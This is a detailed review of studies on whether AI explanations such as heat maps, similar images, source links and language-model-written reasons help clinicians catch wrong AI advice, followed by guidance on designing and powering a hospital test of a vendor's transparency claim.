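The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by eleven points. Adding heat maps recovered only about two of those points, a gain that could easily be due to chance. This is discouraging because heat maps should expose exactly this kind of error.

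Prinster and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of explanation for chest X-rays in a study of 220 physicians. One marked the part of the image that mattered most, and the other showed similar images from past cases. When the AI was right, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with marked regions and 85.3% with similar images. When the AI was wrong, they were right only 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, respectively. Compared with showing similar images, marking the region made good advice more effective but didn't help physicians resist bad advice. It also shortened the time they spent considering the advice, which is welcome only if the advice is right.

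### Four forms of help for physicians and the public

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment so far. *Nature Medicine* published the paper in August 2026 under a different title. In one part of the experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether each skin photo showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. In the other, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each photo, in a task covering 34 skin conditions. Everyone saw 12 photos. The tool was right in exactly 10 of the 12 for the public and in about 79% of cases for the physicians.

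Each participant received one of four forms of help:

- the tool's diagnosis and its confidence, with no explanation
- the same diagnosis with a heat map
- the same diagnosis with three similar photos
- the same diagnosis with written reasons.

A separate model, OpenAI's GPT-4V, wrote the reasons. Xu and colleagues gave it the photo and the tool's diagnosis, right or wrong, and prompted it to write only a list of reasons for that diagnosis. The reasons are therefore plausible by design, but they could be faithful only by luck, since GPT-4V had no information about how the tool had reached its answer.

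The table shows how much people's accuracy changed, in percentage points, from their unaided answers to their answers with help. For physicians, only the first diagnosis they listed counts.

| | Public, all photos | Public, tool right | Public, tool wrong | Physicians, all photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 | +25.8 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 | +21.6 |
| Similar photos | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 | +21.0 |
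| Written reasons | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 | +17.7 |

For the public, written reasons gave the best results on average but the worst when the tool was wrong. Compared with the diagnosis alone, they added 4.8 points when the tool was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. Neither difference is statistically significant by itself, but the tendency to increase both the benefit of right advice and the harm of wrong advice is (p = 0.035). People were following the tool more, which helped on average because the tool was usually right. If the effects stayed the same size, written reasons would give worse average results than the diagnosis alone once the tool's accuracy fell below about 58%.

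The quality of the reasons seems to have made little difference for the public. Three dermatologists scored every explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the tool was right but the explanation was poor, people still gained about 9 to 11 points more from written reasons than from the other two kinds of explanation. GPT-4V rarely described features that weren't in the photo, but it more often cited warning signs that were only partly present. For one unusual but harmless mole that the tool had called a melanoma, it wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half". That may well be true, but a person with no training can't know how much asymmetry a harmless mole may have.

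Almost all of the public's 6-point improvement in overall accuracy came from recognising harmless moles. Their accuracy on these rose by 11 points, while their accuracy on melanomas rose by half a point, which could be chance. The improvement therefore mostly meant fewer false alarms rather than fewer missed melanomas.

Physicians showed the opposite pattern, gaining most from the plain diagnosis and least from written reasons. The 8.1-point difference isn't significant, though, and the plausible range for written reasons compared with the plain diagnosis runs from a loss of about 21 points to a gain of 4. When the tool was wrong, physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any form of help, and the estimated changes were all between 0 and 2.1 points.

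Written reasons improved the match between physicians' confidence and their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI (p = 0.018 for the difference). They were also the only form of help that didn't weaken this match when the tool was wrong. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians thought harder about what the language model had written because they were wary of it.

The p-values are consistent with a few dozen data points rather than hundreds of decisions, so the correlation must compare physicians with one another. It indicates that more confident physicians tended to be more accurate, but not that any of them could tell their own right answers from their wrong ones. The correlation also can't detect general overconfidence, because it would be just as high if every physician were 30 points too sure. Average confidence rose most with written reasons, by 3.5 points,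 even though accuracy rose least with them.

### Resilient physicians, or nothing to lose?

Xu and colleagues describe the physicians as resilient to wrong advice. In the MIT news article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports Xu's explanation that doctors spot faulty reasoning by comparing it with what they know and with a diagnosis they have already formed.

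But the diagnosis these physicians had in mind was usually wrong. Without help, they put the right diagnosis first for only 11.5% of photos and included it among their three suggestions for only 16.1%. The task was hard because they had no patient history and couldn't examine anyone, and most of the photos showed four conditions that the researchers had picked because doctors diagnose them less accurately on dark skin. The low scores create a floor effect, since wrong advice could not lower accuracy much when the physicians had so few right answers to lose.

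A rough calculation suggests that the physicians had few right answers to lose. Only some of them gave an unaided answer before seeing the tool's diagnosis. If the 153 physicians were spread evenly over the experiment's conditions, about 19 did so and then saw written reasons. Each would have seen two or three photos that the tool got wrong, for a total of roughly 48. At 11.5% accuracy, they would have started with five or six right answers. Losing half of these would lower their accuracy on those photos by about 6 points, whereas the public started at about 70% overall and so could fall by 21.

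The exact figure to use here is physicians' unaided accuracy on the photos the tool got wrong, which the preprint plots in a chart but doesn't state in the text or tables. If that accuracy was well above 11.5%, because the tool failed on photos that people found easy, wrong advice could have lowered it more, so the physicians' resilience is more impressive. If it was lower, the result is almost no evidence of resilience.

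Accuracy also doesn't capture most of the harm that wrong advice could have done. Suppose a physician looks at a photo of Lyme disease and thinks it is ringworm, then switches to psoriasis because the tool's diagnosis is psoriasis. Both answers are wrong, so accuracy doesn't change. With about nine in ten first answers wrong, this could have happened often without affecting accuracy. The physicians typed in their diagnoses, so the researchers could count how often a final answer matched the tool's wrong one.

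Xu and colleagues do report a measure of deference, but the floor affects this too. They call participants deferential if they got every photo wrong that the tool got wrong. With two such photos, someone who is right 11.5% of the time and never looks at the tool's advice would count as deferential 78% of the time. This also undermines their finding that deferential participants did worse before they saw any advice, because less skilled people are more likely to meet the definition whether or not they defer.

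The researchers anticipated part of this objection and gave 320 medical students the same task as the physicians. The students relied on the tool more, and the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among them than among physicians after adjustment for other differences. The comparison is sensible because it holds the difficulty of the task constant. But more knowledgeable people are also more likely to diagnose a photo correctly without help, so the gap may reflect skill at diagnosis as well as skill at judging advice.

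The physicians seem to have been reluctant to switch diagnoses in general, like the dermatologists in an earlier section, rather than good at spotting the tool's errors. They may have had good reasons to reject its wrong diagnoses, since a doctor can often tell what a rash isn't without knowing what it is. But if they were good at spotting errors, they should also have accepted most of its right diagnoses. With the tool's help, they put the right diagnosis first for only about 33% of photos, when copying the tool would have given them about 79%. They listed it among their three suggestions for about 60%, so many noted the tool's diagnosis without preferring it to their own.

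Written reasons also did not clearly help physicians tell right advice from wrong. Compared with the plain diagnosis, physicians gained about 10 points less from written reasons when the tool was right and did about 3 points better when it was wrong. Neither difference is significant, and the larger one favors the plain diagnosis. At most, the written reasons made physicians follow the tool less. The preprint's abstract describes physicians as "benefiting irrespective of AI accuracy", but none of the changes with wrong advice differed significantly from zero.

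### Does it matter whether the advice comes first?

In half of the experimental conditions, people saw the tool's diagnosis and explanation along with the photo. After they answered, the advice disappeared and they could reconsider. In the other half, people first answered without the advice, then saw it and answered again. Everyone made two decisions, so neither half had the advantage of an extra chance to answer.

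By the second decision, accuracy did not clearly differ between people who had answered alone first and those who had seen the advice first. Answering alone first put members of the public half a point ahead and physicians 2 points behind. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

Seeing the advice first seemed to increase deference. The share of deferential participants was about 8 percentage points higher among the public and 19 points higher among physicians with written reasons. The gap for physicians shrank to 12 points after adjustment for other differences between the groups, and none of these results was significant. The floor effect also affects the physicians' figures.

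Xu and colleagues nevertheless call this "clear evidence" for letting clinicians decide first, and in the preprint's abstract they report worse outcomes in both groups when wrong advice came first. They are more careful in the published abstract, listed in Stanford University's *All Publications*, where they write that showing the diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias".

Other evidence is mixed on whether clinicians should see the AI's advice before or after giving their own answer. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. One of those studies tested this, and clinicians performed better when the advice came first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first also did better on the final diagnosis. Hospitals may still want clinicians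 to commit to an answer first so that they have something to compare the advice with. But this takes extra time, and hospitals shouldn't expect it alone to raise accuracy.

### Trials with language models

Chanda and colleagues analyzed responses to right and wrong advice separately for CORA, their dermatology tool that cites its sources. As earlier sections described, physicians were more willing to accept both kinds of advice when a source appeared to support it. Overall, physicians switched to CORA's answer in 64.3% of cases where they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer in 64.6% of cases where they were right and it was wrong. They therefore had a real but modest ability to tell right advice from wrong, with a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.7. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers with CORA's help and abandoned 23 right ones.

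Physicians were worse at telling CORA's right advice from its wrong advice when they thought a source supported the answer. They then accepted right advice only 12 percentage points more often than wrong advice, compared with 26 points when they saw no support. The numbers for wrong advice are small, and no group saw CORA's answers without sources, so the study can't establish whether the links made physicians' judgments better or worse.

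In the trial of AI-trained physicians that NEJM Clinician summarises, planted errors in ChatGPT's suggestions led to worse reasoning. The suggestions came with no added explanation. The 44 physicians worked through six fictional cases and chose whether to consult ChatGPT. About 70% did, so some physicians in the group with errors probably never saw the bad advice, and the effect on those who did was probably larger than the group's average. The trial can't show whether the physicians' AI course helped, because everyone had taken it.

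A later trial tested a nudge, a prompt that steers people without restricting their choices, as a fix for the problem. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, along with an accuracy score and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. The scores averaged ratings from three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

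This result is promising, but it averages over cases with right and wrong advice, and half of the cases had wrong advice. Suppose the nudge made physicians more suspicious of everything, raising scores by 20 points when ChatGPT was wrong and lowering them by 5 when it was right. The average gain would be 7.5 points, almost exactly what the trial found. In a clinic where one recommendation in ten is wrong, the same nudge would lower the average score by 2.5 points. If the coloured lights instead helped physicians pick out the errors, the nudge would help in both settings. Distinguishing these possibilities requires separate results for cases with right and wrong advice.

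The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for the other models to catch, because researchers wrote them on purpose. A language model's natural mistakes often come from gaps or biases in training data that other models share, so all four models could make the same mistake, and the light would then be green.

All of these trials used models that newer ones have since overtaken.

| Study | Model that gave the advice or wrote the reasons |
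|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4V, in a version from March 2024 (reasons only) |
| Trial with planted errors | GPT-4o |
| Chanda and colleagues | Llama-4 Scout |
| Trial of the nudge | ChatGPT-5.1 |

In Chanda and colleagues' own tests, accuracy depended on the model. With the same search system, GPT-5 correctly answered 80.5% of questions about newly published skin cases, compared with 62.2% for Llama 4. They used Llama in the physician study because a hospital can run it on its own computers and keep patient data in-house.

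A better model makes fewer errors, so trusting it will do less harm overall, but physicians may not get better at catching the errors that remain. The explanations for those errors may be more convincing, and physicians who seldom see an error have less reason to check for one. On the other hand, the instructions to GPT-4V ruled out any expression of doubt. A newer model that gives evidence for and against its answer might help people more, though none of these trials tested that.

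### What the larger body of studies adds

Jackson and colleagues searched for studies published up to May 2025, so their review doesn't cover the language-model trials from 2026. They included only studies with at least 30 clinicians. Of the 45 studies in the review, 19 tested explanations.

| Effect of explanations | Clinicians' performance (13 studies) | Trust and similar attitudes (10 studies) |
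|---|---|---|
| Increased | 5 | 4 |
| No effect | 6 | 3 |
| Decreased | 2 | 3 |

According to the review's abstract, explainable AI increased clinicians' trust, but only four of the ten studies found an increase. Two of the three decreases in trust occurred when explanations accompanied wrong advice, which a good explanation should lead clinicians to trust less.

In three studies, explanations made wrong advice more harmful. Two of those three are also among the five in which explanations improved performance overall, and Xu's experiment showed the same pattern among the public. A maker could truthfully cite either of these two clinician studies as proof that its explanations work.

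Counting studies is a crude way to weigh them, because a study with 30 clinicians counts as much as one with 400, and a study that found no effect may have been too small to detect one. Jabbour's experiment, one of the six that found no effect on performance, was large enough to rule out a big benefit from heat maps, but some of the other five may have been too small to rule out a big benefit. The studies are also far from ordinary practice. Only two of the 45 took place in real clinical settings, 29 used images or video, and 12 used a simulated AI whose answers the researchers controlled.

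A much more consistent finding, seen in nine of ten studies, is that clinicians performed worse when the advice was wrong. Together, the review and the experiments above do not support a general claim that explanations help clinicians tell right advice from wrong. Some explanations may still help some clinicians with some errors, and two studies found that explanations reduced trust in wrong advice.

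### When an explanation can expose an error

Explanations can help clinicians tell right advice from wrong when clinicians can check them against something independent of the tool. *In Search of Verifiability* similarly argues that an explanation is useful to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer.

Suppose a tool recommends a low dose of a blood thinner and gives the patient's poor kidney function as the reason. The doctor opens the patient's record and finds that the tool used a blood test from last year, when the patient was acutely ill, and that last week's result was normal. The explanation helped the doctor recognize the wrong advice because it contained a claim the doctor could test against the record, a source independent of the tool.

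The explanations in Xu's experiment gave people much less independent evidence about whether the tool was right. GPT-4V was instructed to justify whatever diagnosis it received. The similar photos all came from patients with the disease the tool had named, so if the tool called a person's harmless mole a melanoma, that person saw three photos of melanomas. Neither the explanation nor the similar photos could contradict the tool, so their agreement with it was no evidence that it was right. The photo being diagnosed was independent of the tool, but comparing it with the explanation takes medical knowledge that the public lacked. Even experienced clinicians may lack the relevant knowledge, as in the gestational-age study, where none had trained to judge a fetus's age by eye.

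Whether a check exposes an error depends on where the error is.

| Where the error is | What the clinician can check it against | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about the patient | The record, the scan or the patient | The tool used an old kidney test |
| A claim about medicine | The guideline or trial | The guideline recommends a different dose |
| The step from facts to conclusion | The clinician's own knowledge, or a colleague | The source concerns the right drug but not patients with kidney failure |
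| Something the explanation leaves out | A list of alternatives made without the tool | The chest pain comes from a torn aorta |

Source links mainly help with wrong claims about medicine. Chanda and colleagues found that physicians didn't reliably distinguish a source that was merely on the right topic from one that established the answer. In almost half of the cases where physicians had been right and CORA was wrong, they thought a source supported CORA's answer, although no source could have. These physicians checked whether the source fitted the answer, but a passage about the right disease and drug fits many wrong answers.

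Omissions are harder still to detect, because every statement in the explanation can be true, as in the case of the torn aorta. There, the clinician would need to consider a diagnosis that the tool didn't mention. Xu and colleagues propose that the tool should show features of the case that conflict with its answer when a clinician disagrees with it. In a design described in Zewe's article, the clinician proposes a diagnosis first and the AI then suggests other conditions to consider. Both designs would give clinicians a reason to look for what is missing, but neither has been tested in a trial of this kind.

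Being able to check a tool's advice also doesn't help clinicians if they don't check it or don't know what the result means. Jabbour's heat maps could have exposed the biased models to anyone who asked why a pneumonia diagnosis depended on part of the image outside the lungs, but most of the harm from those models remained. Some clinicians may not have looked closely, and others may have assumed that the model had found something they couldn't see. That assumption is reasonable when a tool often outperforms them, but clinicians who make it can accept almost any strange explanation.

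Checking also takes time. If a doctor spends four minutes reading a guideline passage to check an answer they could have reached alone in four minutes, the tool has saved no time. Explanations are therefore most promising where an answer is hard to find but easy to check, such as a drug interaction in a long medication list. They are least promising where checking means repeating the whole diagnosis, as with a photo of an unfamiliar rash.

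## How should a test of a transparency claim be designed?

Whether an explanation helps depends on the tool, the task and the clinicians, so an experiment on a different product can't settle a maker's claim. A hospital has to test the tool it plans to buy with the clinicians who will use it. Suppose it is considering the blood-thinner tool, whose maker says that source links help doctors trust the tool's advice when the advice is right and doubt it when it is wrong.

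### Turning the claim into numbers

The claim has two halves, and each needs a number. The hospital might decide that the links pass if they meet two conditions:

- When a doctor's first answer is right and the tool is wrong, doctors with links keep their own answer at least 20 percentage points more often than doctors without links.
- When a doctor's first answer is wrong and the tool is right, doctors with links switch at most 5 points less often.

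The second condition stops the links from passing just because they make doctors reject everything.

The hospital should publicly register these conditions and its planned analysis before it recruits anyone. Otherwise, someone can choose the most flattering measure afterwards, such as the lowest of the three over-reliance rates in the earlier 100-case example.

Registering an analysis in advance lets readers see any later changes to it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI advice on 228 US critical care physicians. The registered analysis used experts' ratings of each decision on a seven-point scale, but the main results use a simpler measure, the share of decisions with the top rating. The paper discloses this change and reports the registered analysis, which led to the same conclusions,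 in a supplement.

### Four groups

Every doctor first answers each case alone. The hospital assigns doctors at random to four groups, which differ in what they see before answering again.

| Group | What doctors see before their second answer | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | The case again | Shows how much a second look helps |
| Prediction alone | The tool's answer | Shows what the answer does without an explanation |
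| Real explanation | The answer and the maker's explanation | Tests the claim |
| Uninformative explanation | The answer and an equally long, equally polished text that doesn't help doctors judge it | Shows whether the content matters |

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) is typical of experiments with only the first three groups. It could show whether adding an explanation changed decisions, but not whether people were responding to the explanation's content. The fourth group is worth including because empty explanations can raise trust.

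The hardest control to set up is an explanation that gives the reader no useful information about the case. For this, *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used explanations written for a different case. Adding text raised readers' confidence regardless of its content, and explanations didn't make readers more accurate. The readers were language models judging energy forecasts, so the results are weak evidence about clinicians.

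An explanation taken from another patient's case could contain obvious mistakes, such as the wrong age, and doctors would rightly distrust the tool. In *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations* (2022), people made larger errors when explanations didn't match the predictions. A misleading explanation is therefore a poor control, because the real one may seem helpful by comparison even if it is useless. A better control would be true but unhelpful, such as a paragraph on how blood thinners work with a link to a genuine guideline that doesn't cover kidney failure. Doctors who aren't taking part in the test should first confirm that this control doesn't help them tell the tool's right answers from its wrong ones.

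The real explanation should beat both the prediction alone and the uninformative text. If it beats the prediction alone but not the uninformative text, doctors may just be responding to having something to read. If it beats only the uninformative text, that text may have made doctors do worse.

A finding that explanations have no effect is more convincing if something else in the same experiment does have one. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), people switched to the AI's answer significantly more often when they saw its confidence score, but not when they saw an explanation. The experiment was therefore sensitive enough to detect at least one change in behaviour.

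### Separating the prediction from the explanation

Researchers can also show each participant the prediction first and then the explanation. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this with 27 master's students, who solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a pattern. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw either a written explanation or a heat map. They could change their answer at each stage.

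| | Alone | After the prediction | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Because the students saw the prediction before the explanation, the effects of each could be separated. Their accuracy rose with the prediction, but their confidence rose only after the explanation. The explanation also didn't help them catch errors, since their accuracy when the AI was wrong was 34% both before and after they saw the explanation. If they had seen the prediction and explanation together, both accuracy and confidence would probably have risen, and a tool's maker could have credited the explanation with both.

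As in the fetal-age study, a third look alone may have made some people more confident. Showing an uninformative explanation at the same stage would have helped rule this out. The study was also small, and Cohen and colleagues didn't calculate in advance how many people they needed, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

Two other choices by Cohen and colleagues are worth avoiding. Each student worked through two blocks of up to eight puzzles, and a block ended early once the student's first answer had differed from the AI's four times. This limited fatigue, but it meant that students' answers determined how many puzzles they saw, so a fixed set of cases is safer. Students were also told that the AI was about 76% accurate, a rough average of two models that scored 87.9% and 62.5%. Those who believed this figure would have trusted the better model too little and the weaker one too much.

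To judge the maker's claim, I would still use separate groups, because doctors in practice will usually see the answer and its explanation together. Showing the two in stages is more useful for finding out where an effect comes from.

In a second experiment with visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues used separate groups of 20 and found no significant benefit from adding explanations to predictions. They chose each group's ten puzzles separately so that every group would see six right predictions and four wrong ones, so some groups may have had harder puzzles. A hospital can avoid this problem by giving every group the same cases.

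Written explanations from a language model clearly helped in a third experiment, on logic questions from a law-school admission test. They raised acceptance of right answers from 62.5% to 89.2% and correction of wrong ones from 27.5% to 47.5%. A maker should hope for both changes. Because explanations helped with one task and not the other, a good result on reading X-rays would be weak evidence about choosing drug doses.

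### Choosing clinicians and cases

The participants should be the tool's intended users, including any junior doctors who will use it at night. Students and enthusiastic specialists may respond differently. Sivaraman and colleagues recruited the right profession, but their participants were mostly academic physicians willing to join a study about AI.

The hospital can collect cases by running the tool on past patients and having experts decide the right answers without seeing the tool's output. For sepsis, where several treatments can be reasonable, Sivaraman and colleagues had five specialists rate every option so that the researchers could judge the quality of each decision instead of its agreement with the AI. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose a top-rated option 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. When the advice was poor,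 they often chose a good treatment that was close to the recommended one. A test that recorded only whether they followed the advice would have missed this.

Cases also need to be hard enough for help to matter, but not too hard. If doctors already get 97% right alone, a good explanation can barely improve their accuracy (a ceiling effect). In the second puzzle experiment, people without AI were right only 24.6% of the time, the same floor effect as in the skin-photo study. A pilot with a few doctors can identify cases that some get right and others get wrong.

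The test should include more errors than doctors would normally see, but they should be errors the tool actually made. Researchers often plant made-up ones instead. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI rating. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

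Planting errors lets researchers measure over-reliance with few participants, but the tool never made these errors, so researchers have to invent explanations for them. The test then measures the researchers' writing as well as the maker's product. Using the tool's real errors avoids this problem because they come with the explanations that doctors would actually see.

The other problem is that frequent errors, planted or real, can change how much people trust the tool. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model decision-makers who follow a tool less as they see it make more mistakes. In their model, the error rate a researcher chooses affects the behaviour being measured. If Dratsch's radiologists became suspicious because 30% of the ratings were wrong, they might follow wrong advice even more often in ordinary work, where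 errors are rarer. Raji and Liu based their simulation on court data, so we don't know how large any such effect would be in clinicians.

The hospital can reduce this problem by not telling doctors which answers were wrong until the test is over. It can also give a small extra group of doctors a set of cases with the tool's normal error rate. If this group accepts correct advice much more often than the main groups, the extra errors have probably made the main groups more suspicious.

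### Adjusting for the error rate in practice

To correct for the extra errors, the hospital should report results for right and wrong advice separately, then combine them using the error rate it expects in practice, *e*:

accuracy in practice = (1 − *e*) × accuracy with right advice + *e* × accuracy with wrong advice

Suppose the test has 12 cases, and the tool gives wrong advice in two of them. Source links raise doctors' accuracy by 12 points when the tool is wrong and lower it by 1 point when the tool is right, so average accuracy in the test rises by about 1.2 points. If the tool is wrong in only 5% of cases in practice, the links lower average accuracy by about 0.35 points. The links might still be worthwhile if the errors they prevent are the dangerous ones, but the maker couldn't claim that the links make doctors more accurate overall.

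The formula assumes that the errors in the test are typical of the tool's errors. If half of the test errors involve children but the hospital treats few children, the hospital should weight each type of error separately.

### How many clinicians?

The number of times that doctors with a right first answer meet wrong advice usually determines how large the test must be. Suppose doctors who see only the prediction keep their right answer 70% of the time, and the hospital wants to detect a fall to 50% in the group with explanations. A common choice is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size if it exists, with a two-sided 5% significance test. The number of such decisions needed in each group is approximately

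*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 90

The same number of decisions would be enough to detect a rise from 50% to 70%. Detecting a fall from 70% to 60% would take about 350 per group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

If each doctor sees 12 cases, including two where the tool is wrong, only the tool-error cases that the doctor gets right alone provide useful decisions. If doctors get 60% of those cases right alone, each provides 1.2 useful decisions on average, and the hospital needs 75 doctors per group to reach 90 decisions. Forty-five would be enough only if every doctor got both cases right alone.

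The sample size also has to allow for clustering. Two decisions by the same doctor provide less information than two by different doctors, because a stubborn doctor will probably keep both answers. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of decisions per doctor and ρ measures how alike one doctor's decisions are. Sivaraman and colleagues planned for values of ρ between 0.1 and 0.4. If *m* is two, the maximum number of useful decisions per doctor, that range would raise the sample size from 75 per group to between 83 and 105.

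Four groups of 105 make 420 doctors, which few hospitals could recruit alone. Sivaraman and colleagues recruited 247 participants from lists of 1,691 physicians. Giving each doctor 24 cases with four errors would double the work, but if ρ is 0.4, the same cautious calculation only reduces each group from 105 doctors to 83. Several hospitals may need to share a test, or the tool's maker could pay independent researchers to run one.

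The test is harder to run well when the tool is more accurate. The table shows what would happen if the hospital used 12 ordinary cases per doctor without adding errors. It again assumes that doctors working alone would be right in 60% of the cases the tool gets wrong, and it ignores clustering.

| Tool's error rate | Average errors in 12 cases | Doctors needed per group | Past cases needed to find 24 errors |
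|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 2 | 75 | 144 |
| 5% | 0.6 | 250 | 480 |
| 1% | 0.12 | 1,250 | 2,400 |

Searching past cases for errors is much cheaper than recruiting 1,250 doctors, so collecting real errors in advance remains practical even for a very accurate tool. But the few errors such a tool makes may be on cases that doctors also find hard. If doctors working without the tool were right in only 30% of those cases, the number of doctors needed would double again.

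### Allowing for differences between doctors and cases

The analysis should account for the fact that some doctors are more stubborn than others and some wrong advice is more convincing. A mixed-effects model does this by treating the doctors and cases in the test as samples from larger populations:

log odds of keeping a right answer = group effect + doctor effect + case effect

The hospital wants to know the group effect. The doctor and case effects, called random effects, adjust for how far each doctor or case differs from the average. If the analysis leaves out the doctor effect, it treats a few stubborn doctors' many decisions as independent evidence. If it leaves out the case effect, a result that depends on one unusually convincing mistake can look like a general finding.

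*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, included a random effect for participants but not for cases. Sivaraman and colleagues included both, but six cases are too few to show how much cases vary. If every doctor in the blood-thinner test saw the same two errors, no statistical model could show whether the links help with other errors. The hospital should collect a larger pool of errors, such as 24, and give each doctor two at random, using the same pool for every group.

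Links may also help with some errors and not others, so the statistical model should let the group effect vary between cases. The simple sample-size formula doesn't account for this variation, so the hospital can instead simulate the whole test with plausible numbers and count how often the planned analysis detects the effect.

The analysis also has to match the design. Nicolson and colleagues measured the same ten clinicians with and without explanations, but used a test meant for two separate groups to compare their average errors. That test doesn't account for the fact that each clinician produced both results, which can hide a small but consistent change.

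### Expectations, incentives and order

People may perform differently because they think they have help. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), participants did better and responded faster with a fake AI system, even after the researchers told them to expect poor performance. A warning is therefore not enough to remove the effect of expectations. This is another reason to compare doctors who get the real explanation with others who also have the tool, not only with doctors who have no tool.

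Doctors may also try to give the researchers the result they seem to want, which is called a demand effect. An invitation to "a study of how explanations improve trust" reveals that result. A neutral invitation to a study of dosing decisions is better, and each doctor should see only one version of the tool. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) takes this approach for a fact-checking tool, showing each participant one type of explanation or none, but showing everyone both right and wrong AI verdicts. Trust questionnaires should come after all the decisions, so that doctors aren't prompted to think about trust while making them.

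When a test has no consequences, doctors can finish most easily by agreeing with the tool. Cohen and colleagues paid participants for each right answer, while Sivaraman and colleagues offered a flat $75. Payment for accuracy gives doctors a reason to check the advice, but if every right answer earns the same, a doctor loses no more for missing a dangerous overdose than for ordering a needless blood test. The hospital could pay more for right answers in cases where mistakes do the most harm. It should also set a realistic time limit, since doctors with unlimited time may read sources they would skip on a ward.

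The order of cases matters because people tire, learn and react to early mistakes. If the tool's errors all come at the end, a fall in accuracy could be due to fatigue. Each doctor should see the cases in a different random order. Researchers who show two kinds of explanation to the same people should vary that order too. In the staged puzzle study, students who started with written explanations got 43.1% right early on, compared with 20.0% for those who started with heat maps. With so few students, this difference may be due to chance, but it could easily distort a comparison between the two kinds of explanation.

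### Learning during the test

Doctors may use explanations differently on the fiftieth case than on the first. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with changes of this kind. They divide the total effect of assistance at a given point into two parts:

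total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is the effect of help on someone who gets it for the first time at that point. The habituation effect is how much earlier exposure changes that effect. Suppose source links improve doctors' accuracy by 4 points on first use, but by only 1 point after doctors have used them for 50 cases. The habituation effect is −3 points, perhaps because doctors have stopped opening the links. A short test would overstate the long-term benefit.

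Some trials randomise each case, so the same doctor has help with some patients and not others. Wang and Baiocchi show that this gives biased results if earlier help affects later decisions. For example, a doctor who learns from explanations that the tool often uses old kidney tests will also catch that mistake in cases without explanations. The two kinds of case will then look similar, and the trial will understate the benefit. Sivaraman and colleagues' comparison with unaided decisions has this kind of weakness, because each physician decided one randomly chosen case without advice and the others with it. Assigning each doctor to one group avoids the problem.

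For longer tests, Wang and Baiocchi propose that some clinicians always get help, some never get it, and others start or stop at different times. Those who stop show whether they have become better or worse at working alone. This design needs more clinicians, so a hospital with few could instead keep the four groups and compare early cases with late ones.

### When averages hide opposite effects

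An explanation can help some people and mislead others. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people without AI experience who saw written explanations switched to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. For people with AI experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%. An average across both groups would hide that the inexperienced users could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones and were misled more often.

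The hospital should name a few subgroups in advance, such as junior and senior doctors. If it searches through twenty characteristics afterwards, at least one will probably seem to matter just by chance. It should also plot every doctor's results, but most of the variation between doctors will be due to luck because each doctor sees only two tool errors.

To find out which individuals benefit, a test needs many more cases per person, with and without explanations, as in the fetal-age study. Even in that study, some of the variation between clinicians may have been chance, so a hospital shouldn't use one such test to decide who gets explanations.

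### What to report

Two guidelines list what researchers should report about clinical AI studies. DECIDE-AI (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022, *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*) covers small, early studies in live care. CONSORT-AI (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*) adds 14 items to the general CONSORT checklist for randomised trials. Much of DECIDE-AI is also useful for a test that uses past cases instead of live care.

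| What to report | What the guidelines ask for |
|---|---|
| Right answers kept against wrong advice, and switches to right advice, with the number of decisions in each group | DECIDE-AI asks for agreement with the tool and changes of mind, but not for separate results for right and wrong advice |
| Accuracy in the test and at the expected error rate | Both ask for the planned outcomes, but not for this adjustment |
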